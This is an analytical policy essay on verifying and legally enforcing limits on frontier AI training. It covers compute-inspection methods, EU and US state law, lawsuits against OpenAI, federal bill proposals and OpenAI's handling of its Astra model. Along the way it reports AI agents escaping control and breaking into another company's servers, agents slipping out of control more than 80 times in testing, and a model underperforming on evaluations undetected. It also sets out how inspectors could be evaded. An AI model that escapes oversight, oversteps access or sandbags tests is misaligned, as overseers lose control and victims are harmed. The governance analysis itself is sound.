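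Measuring how much work chips have done is harder than recognising its pattern. The same energy can support very different amounts of computation, depending on the numbers involved and how the chip stores them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% if inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, 5.9% equals the output of 590 chips, which may be enough for a modest reinforcement learning run.

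### Why the task is getting harder

Much of the computing in an RL run goes into having the model attempt tasks. This is inference, and from outside it may look like ordinary service to customers. The weight updates that reveal training are a smaller part of the work, as they were in the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Neither they nor Kimpson tested RL, so their detection rates may overstate how reliably the kind of training that OpenAI paused can be detected.

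A developer can also use some chips for the attempts and others for the updates. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000, and only 100 of them update the weights. Inspectors who can recognise only the updates are looking for 0.1% of the fleet instead of 1%, and need 2,995 inspections instead of 299. Limits on connections between chips also help less, because the chips making the attempts don't need fast links.

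Weight snapshots should detect RL better than power readings do. The chips that generate the model's attempts run only inference, but they keep receiving new weights, so their snapshots would differ from the frozen checkpoint. Checking an RL transcript is harder. Shavit suggests that developers could commit to their training data before a run begins, which makes a false transcript more difficult to construct. But in RL the model produces much of the data during the run, so developers can't commit to that data in advance.

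Developers can spread training over several sites or companies. If ten equal fleets each devote 0.1% of their chips to one forbidden run, an inspector who checks 299 chips in one fleet has only a 26% chance of finding a chip used in the run. Checking 299 in every fleet raises the chance to about 95%. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one, which requires an inspectorate with access to all of them.

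Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method cuts the chips needed for a run from 1% of the fleet to 0.5%, inspectors need 598 inspections instead of 299. If the chips also become twice as fast, they need 1,197. Shavit is somewhat reassured that the most advanced runs will probably remain very large. That helps with rules on frontier models, but a halted model stays just as dangerous while other developers move ahead, and improving it takes less and less computing.

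### Keeping the developer's secrets

A developer has good reasons not to let inspectors read its weights, training data and code, and its servers also hold customers' data. The problem is worse between rival states, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explores how this might work for five families of possible agreements.

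Hashes commit the developer to a particular set of files without revealing them. For checks that require the files themselves, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from every outside network. The developer loads the real transcript there, the cluster checks it against the hashes and reruns the chosen segments, and the inspectors learn only whether it passed.

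Both sides still have to trust the cluster. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating the computation on several different kinds of trusted hardware, so that someone cheating would have to corrupt all of them. It also suggests wiping memory to guard against evasion and leaks. Cankaya and colleagues' network device uses optical splitters to let the developer see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it consists only of hashes.

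With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove mathematically that a statement about its training is true without revealing anything else, so it would not need to hand over the files. Researchers are only beginning to prototype such proofs for training, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. MIRI's overview treats them as a tentative fallback.

Power sensors never touch the data, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals like these to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. An inspector's recordings could therefore be worth stealing. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, compared with ten million for Gargiulo and Kulp's, and still caught the hidden training, so inspectors may be able to collect much less detail than their instruments allow.

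## What laws and governments can order

An inspector who catches a company secretly training a model it was supposed to have stopped training cannot end the run. Ending it requires a government with the legal power to order a halt, and even then the company may not obey unless the penalty is large. Most laws written for frontier AI restrict releases more firmly than training. The most direct legal challenge to unsafe training so far is a lawsuit by California that relies on older, more general laws.

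| Instrument | What it reaches | Who can invoke it | What they must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly release | The European Commission | For a fine, that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Release, development and use | The Commission, indirectly, when it judges compliance with the Act | That the developer went ahead with a risk it could not accept under its own criteria | None of its own |
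| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework covers | The state attorney general | That the developer broke its framework or another duty, such as reporting incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The state attorney general | That the developer broke one of the Act's duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
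| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Release and training, if a court agrees | The state attorney general | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, or a public nuisance | Court orders, loss of profits and $2,500 per violation |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Nobody | Not applicable | None |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model for risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights.

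The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who refuse.

During talks with the Commission, a developer may offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission may make them binding. This is a good way to turn a promise into a duty, because the Commission can reject vague wording first.

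The Act is much weaker on training. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore order OpenAI to withdraw Astra from Europe, but it would have little basis for stopping work on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. A model of that kind was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025.

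Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code has much the same weakness as OpenAI's wording, "sufficiently minimize". It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking the commitment on an unreleased model, since the Code is voluntary and the Act exempts most work on models before release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law doesn't require official approval of the framework, or of a model before its release. Its effect on training therefore depends on what each company wrote in its framework. OpenAI's framework has a halt clause for Critical models, so OpenAI could be fined for breaking it. Under SB 53, the state has no training rule to enforce against a company whose framework doesn't contain one.

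The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses companies that violate their own safety policies. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already done this by publishing a safety policy in August and then violating it with the release of Grok Code Fast 1. At the time, no AI safety law prohibited this.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as bypassing another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the request as a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer rules. The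 amendment would have applied to the activity behind the July attack, but OpenAI asked for a monitoring requirement, which would not by itself require a company to stop a dangerous run.

New York came closer to a true release restriction. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

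The original ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" would have let the state argue that a release was too dangerous even if the company had followed its own framework. Courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time, though developers could fairly complain that the term is vague and that they would learn what it meant only in court. Without the ban, New York can mostly check only whether a company completed the required paperwork and kept its own promises.

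Two other California bills concern the people who check AI systems. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Both bills could make outside checks more credible, but neither was designed to let an official halt a model.

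### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company launched that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and described the rating as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), these are meant to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

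OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes other safeguards that were in place. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. These measures mainly guard against users with bad intentions, while the complaint was about what the model might do by itself.

The Midas Project held that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

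OpenAI published that clarification in a document released with the model, after it had already decided to release it. If a company can decide what its own rule means when the rule becomes inconvenient, a duty to comply with the rule does little to constrain it. The system card also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't refute OpenAI, because a model can do long tasks under supervision without being highly autonomous. But the difference is one of degree, and OpenAI judged it for its own model.

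OpenAI's reading is still possible. A model that can hack but loses track of its goal after a few minutes is much less likely to escape than one that can pursue a plan for days, so it would make sense to require the safeguards only for the second. But a reader of the framework could not have known that this was the rule.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. No fine or ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the required safeguards against misaligned models.

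Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) summarises another set of allegations that the Midas Project made in September. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI is supposed to rate every new model from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project could find no such ratings for the preview or full release of GPT-5.6, or for Astra.

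OpenAI said it complied with the law and had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that the framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, so it can't replace the missing rating. This complaint is easier to judge than the first because anyone can look for four numbers in a published document, whereas the first would require a court to decide how autonomous a model was.

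SB 53 makes a company's own text legally binding, but nobody has yet shown that California can enforce ambiguous parts of that text. A judge might read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But judges are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. A careful lawyer would probably advise the next developer to promise less in its own text.

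A company can also choose which of its promises become legally enforceable. thezvi sees Anthropic's separate compliance framework as the document it submits to meet legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one "for real". If the compliance framework is weaker than the policy, the state can enforce only the weaker promises.

### Suing over training

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His office accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case therefore concerns OpenAI's conduct before any release.

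California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance because the potential harm from its unsafe testing outweighed the testing's social value.

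Bonta also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. A deception claim could be another way to enforce a framework. The state would have to prove that the public was misled about how OpenAI handled its models, rather than that the company broke a particular clause.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He cited the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, though they are a reason to sue those developers too. The later improvements may matter more to a judge deciding whether an order is still necessary.

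According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been minor. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would come to $400,000. The state also wants the court to order changes and take any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

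At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mainly over harm they say ChatGPT causes to children and adults. thezvi reports that eight states suing the company are asking courts to forbid further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. They also want courts to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until OpenAI can ensure they will be aligned with human values.

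A court seems unlikely to grant this in cases mainly about a chatbot's advice, but if one did, the order would restrict training much more broadly than anything in OpenAI's framework. A ban on all testing would also be hard to lift, because OpenAI would need to test models to show that its new safeguards worked.

### Fines in minutes and days

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to the Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At $40 billion a year, revenue is about $110 million a day, or $76,000 a minute.

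| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | 2 seconds |
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The maximum EU fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If OpenAI's revenue that year had been half its current annual rate, the maximum would be $600 million, which it now earns in five and a half days. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to developers whose turnover is below €500 million.

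California would need to prove 1,200 violations of SB 53, each fined at the maximum of $1 million, to match a $1.2 billion fine. A company could easily gain more than $1 million by breaking the law. For example, suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue releases a new model a month early, and this raises its revenue for that month by 2%. It would bring in an extra $67 million, far more than the maximum fine for one violation.

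The SB 53 fine by itself looks far too small to make a company comply with a costly hold, although companies have other reasons to obey, including lawsuits, bad publicity and staff who might resign. The maximum EU fine is big enough to influence a decision, but a company might still risk it if it thought a few weeks' lead would decide who dominated the market.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but no one can enforce it in court.

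The administration has usually relied on voluntary arrangements, as in the June executive order on reviewing models before release. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 was an exception.

Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But he thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, because even one company backing out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The accord may still help by getting companies used to outside auditors before a law requires them, but it gives an auditor who finds a dangerous training run no way to stop it.

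### Three proposals for federal law

Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November. His company had earlier circulated a much weaker draft bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a much stronger one.

| Proposal | What it reaches | Who could invoke it | What they must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Release, training and internal use | A government agency | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities above a threshold without the required protections | The agency blocks the model |
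| Anthropic's draft bill | Release, internal use and apparently development | The Commerce Department, through a federal court in Washington | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe of one of three kinds | The court suspends the model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Release and development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | That a system is superintelligent, or that work on advanced AI broke the pause | Dissolution of the company and up to 20 years in prison |

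### Amodei's five principles

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, gives a detailed summary of the principles:

1. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
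3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the protections required at each, and block models that crossed a threshold without them.

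The fifth principle would turn the basic structure of a frontier safety framework into law. An agency, instead of the developer, would set the thresholds, decide whether a model had crossed them and judge the model's safeguards. It could act before a model posed an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, called the waiting periods in Amodei's plan "too fast" and argued that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The plan partly addresses this by letting the agency lengthen the wait substantially. But an agency could struggle to do so over the objections of companies with billions of dollars at stake, so the length written into the original law would matter a lot.

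Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is serious because Astra can underperform on tests without being caught. An agency could require strong protections whenever tests were inconclusive, but then it would have to block many models that might be harmless.

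thezvi makes a similar point about the risk assessments and doubts that a law could specify a report that companies would find hard to game. Embedded evaluators might help, since they could compare the report with what they saw inside the company.

Others think the plan gives the government or large companies too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will shield those companies from competition.

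Hot Air adds that many potential evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Much of that argument is insinuation, but evaluators' independence is a real problem in a small field where many people know each other. Amodei would let government employees do the evaluations, which would help if the government could hire enough experts. He also replies that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

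The most common objection, made by Hot Air among others, is that the law would bind only American developers when Chinese ones are close behind. Hot Air notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks just 0.6 points behind Astra on one index. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He proposes slowing China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. The National reports that he supports the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act for this purpose.

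The fifth principle could reduce that lead more than the waiting period would, because an agency might block a model for as long as its protections were inadequate. Whether the lead would last depends on how well the export controls worked, which nobody can guarantee.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states largely free to go further. Companies would remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they obeyed the new rules.

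### Anthropic's draft bill

The bill that Anthropic had already been showing to members of Congress would limit the government's power considerably more. Politico first reported the bill's terms, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes them. To block a model, the government would have to show that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

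Independent evaluators would regularly assess the developer. The developer could pay them, as long as their pay didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it on its own.

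*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) explains that, to block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would owe the department's findings no deference and would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer. Nathan Calvin called this standard of proof "absurdly high". The draft would also stop states from suspending a model's development or use themselves.

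Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never can. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse after Commerce gave it less than 90 minutes to comply with the order on Fable 5. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, also thought limiting emergency powers could make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

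thezvi answers that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. That seems right for a short suspension. The government could act within hours, and a judge could require it to justify the order within days. Anthropic would then have had a hearing much sooner than the 18 days its models were restricted.

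Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by saying they came directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for. The draft would require the government to show that harm on that scale is about to happen, which is far harder to prove. The Hugging Face attack caused far less damage than that, so Commerce probably could not have met this standard for the models involved, even while their agents were inside another company's servers.

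The imminence requirement is especially unsuitable for training. Halting a run early is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, but at that stage there may be no imminent catastrophe to show a judge. Cimino pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, which thezvi accepts is a big improvement on earlier proposals. But a court would probably use this power only after something had already gone badly wrong.

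Critics also disliked that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats in Congress have resisted weakening the safeguards that California, Illinois and New York have enacted. Bullock warned that without government licensing, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on state powers and was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

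Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a framework that Anthropic published in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the framework called for mandatory testing for the draft's three kinds of danger and for dangers from automated AI research. It would have applied to developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Hot Air objects that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. If the June revenue and budget tests still applied, this low threshold would bring few small companies under the bill.

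The FRONTIER Act, already introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bullock considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules, but better on auditors' access to information.

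When Amodei's essay appeared a few weeks later, Bullock agreed with much of it but thought Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. The only federal bill Anthropic had promoted did almost none of what the essay recommended. Cimino said the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. That may be true of the fifth principle, but it doesn't explain why the draft needed such a high standard of proof. Anthropic could settle the matter by publicly supporting a bill that contains all five principles.

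### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and created a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, so the bill would cover training far more fully than any existing American law.

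MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that under the bill, a company could face a "corporate death penalty", losing its charter and having to dissolve. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company can't treat dissolution as a business expense, but a court might hesitate to order it unless the violation was deliberate.

The definition of superintelligence would probably cause the most trouble. The official summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An opponent could argue that some current models already qualify. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to the danger the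 sponsors describe but very hard to test for safely.

In a statement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the ban would also halt other capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Amodei would make a new model wait before developing AI and forbid only full self-improvement without humans. Sanders thinks slowing down is not enough, and compares AI developers to drivers heading for a cliff who need to brake.

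Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and careful developers can make it safe. The bill's sponsors respond to the first point by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would begin whether or not other countries agreed. They disagree with Amodei that careful developers can make AI safe. Some people in the industry support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

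The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and Trump opposed sweeping federal oversight.

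## Whether open-ended frameworks constrain developers

Congress seems unlikely to restrict training soon, so the main limits on training in the United States are the ones developers write for themselves. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but this only limits the company if the framework prohibits something, and critics argue that OpenAI's framework prohibits very little.

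### What OpenAI can decide for itself

OpenAI sets the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, judges whether a model has reached one, and decides whether the safeguards are "sufficient". It can also rewrite the framework, which it called "a living document" in 2023. So the company could avoid almost any hold without breaking a rule. If tests suggested that a model was Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI could conclude that the model had not broken into "many" hardened systems. It could also raise the threshold, as it did for biology in 2025, or accept the rating and find its existing safeguards sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment" because its level of assurance is vague.

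Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined this problem more systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for the people who use it. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a wall prevents a car from passing. Applying this to the framework, they graded how strongly its provisions push OpenAI's leadership and the board's safety committee towards an action. A provision might allow, encourage, request or demand the action, and nobody can work around a demand.

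They found that the framework makes requests but no demands. For instance, it requests that leadership answer to the board's committee, but it allows leadership to bypass risk evaluations and reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). They also found that version 2 requests evaluations in only three of the 24 categories on a list of AI risks.

The count of categories is not very informative, because the list includes problems such as environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, which a framework about mass casualties was never meant to cover. The reported lack of demands also follows almost directly from the method, because Coggins and colleagues describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and a document cannot physically stop a chief executive. A framework with exact numbers and no exceptions would presumably get the same result.

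The study's findings about who can overrule whom are more useful, because a company could easily write these rules differently. OpenAI could have required the SAG's agreement before releasing a High model, but chose not to. The study also predates January 2026, when California's SB 53 began to require developers to follow their frameworks. The law adds outside pressure but doesn't reduce OpenAI's discretion.

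### Do companies keep vague promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The promises included testing models for dangers, protecting weights and reporting on safety. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator it had publicly shown it met by the end of 2024.

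The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This is worrying because training restrictions depend on good security.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, and it might have had good reasons not to disclose its security measures. The study is therefore better evidence about transparency than about conduct. The choice of indicators also makes OpenAI's high score less reassuring. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, which any large developer could satisfy, and none requires a company to delay a product or stop a training run. A company could therefore score 100% without ever having kept a promise that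 required a major sacrifice.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. OpenAI's rule for Critical models sets a goal, which is to meet a standard for safeguards and security, but doesn't specify what evidence would show that OpenAI had met it.

### What open wording is good for

In April 2025 OpenAI could not have listed all the safeguards that Astra would need. Few people writing a safety policy would have thought to mention the software-installation service through which the Hugging Face agents escaped. A requirement for sufficient safeguards covers such a route as soon as someone discovers it. Under a fixed checklist, OpenAI could have met every listed requirement and kept training without closing the route.

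Open wording also lets a company act quickly. On 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it didn't have to amend the framework first.

But OpenAI had the same freedom to do too little. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model behind the July attack because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule requiring staff to monitor every frontier model with access to tools would have covered that model regardless of its perceived abilities. A good framework probably needs fixed minimum requirements like this as well as a general duty to do whatever else is necessary.

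People can cite even a vague rule once it is public. An employee who opposes a launch can quote it to a manager, and a board member can ask for evidence that safeguards are sufficient. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because OpenAI had published a framework that outsiders could compare with its conduct.

Companies may also make fewer specific promises if they find that each one exposes them to fines and bad publicity. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" in version 2 of its framework, but who also welcomed the update and pointed out that it "wasn't strictly required". OpenAI says the framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

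Developers have also borne costs while operating under such rules. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), yet it initially limited Astra's most advanced security functions to a few partners. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Neither company seems to have quantified these costs, and it is hard to know how much of them the frameworks caused.

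### What OpenAI promised and what it did with Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models between 7 August 2026, when it announced that Astra might be Critical, and 3 September, when it began releasing the model. The table compares OpenAI's conduct with the main provisions of version 2.

| What version 2 provides | What OpenAI did | Did it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision | Tightened security and monitoring 25 days before designating Astra as Critical | Yes |
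| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, then designated Astra under the 2025 text | No |
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new security requirements and continued the rest | Impossible to judge |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Moved jobs to more secure environments over several weeks | Impossible to judge |
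| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient on 1 September and limited access to advanced cyber functions | It made the judgement, but outsiders can't confirm it |
| Publish test results, safeguards and the reasons for release | Published an announcement and a system card | Yes |
| Announce any use of the marginal-risk clause | Announced none | No sign of a breach |

OpenAI had only expected to update the framework in time, but this expectation was its main excuse for having such thin rules on Critical models. It had 16 months to make the update, yet when it designated Astra, it linked to the April 2025 version as the framework in force. More concrete rules came later. For example, by 18 November, 11 weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had a system that automatically stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

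Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when Astra became Critical and when the company finished specifying the Critical standard. OpenAI has not published either date. If the duty to halt began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI probably had its standard by then and didn't need to halt anything. If Astra was already Critical when staff tested it in early August, the duty began at least 25 days earlier.

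On 7 August OpenAI said it was still implementing stricter controls. On 18 August it reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, while some Astra training continued. Development may therefore have continued for several days while Astra was Critical and the standard was unfinished. It is equally possible that OpenAI had written the standard before 7 August and was only putting it into practice.

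The standard is also unclear. OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" criminals from using it against well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify what test results would be good enough. OpenAI published the results of Astra's jailbreak tests without explaining what score would have been too low, though it may well have set a threshold internally.

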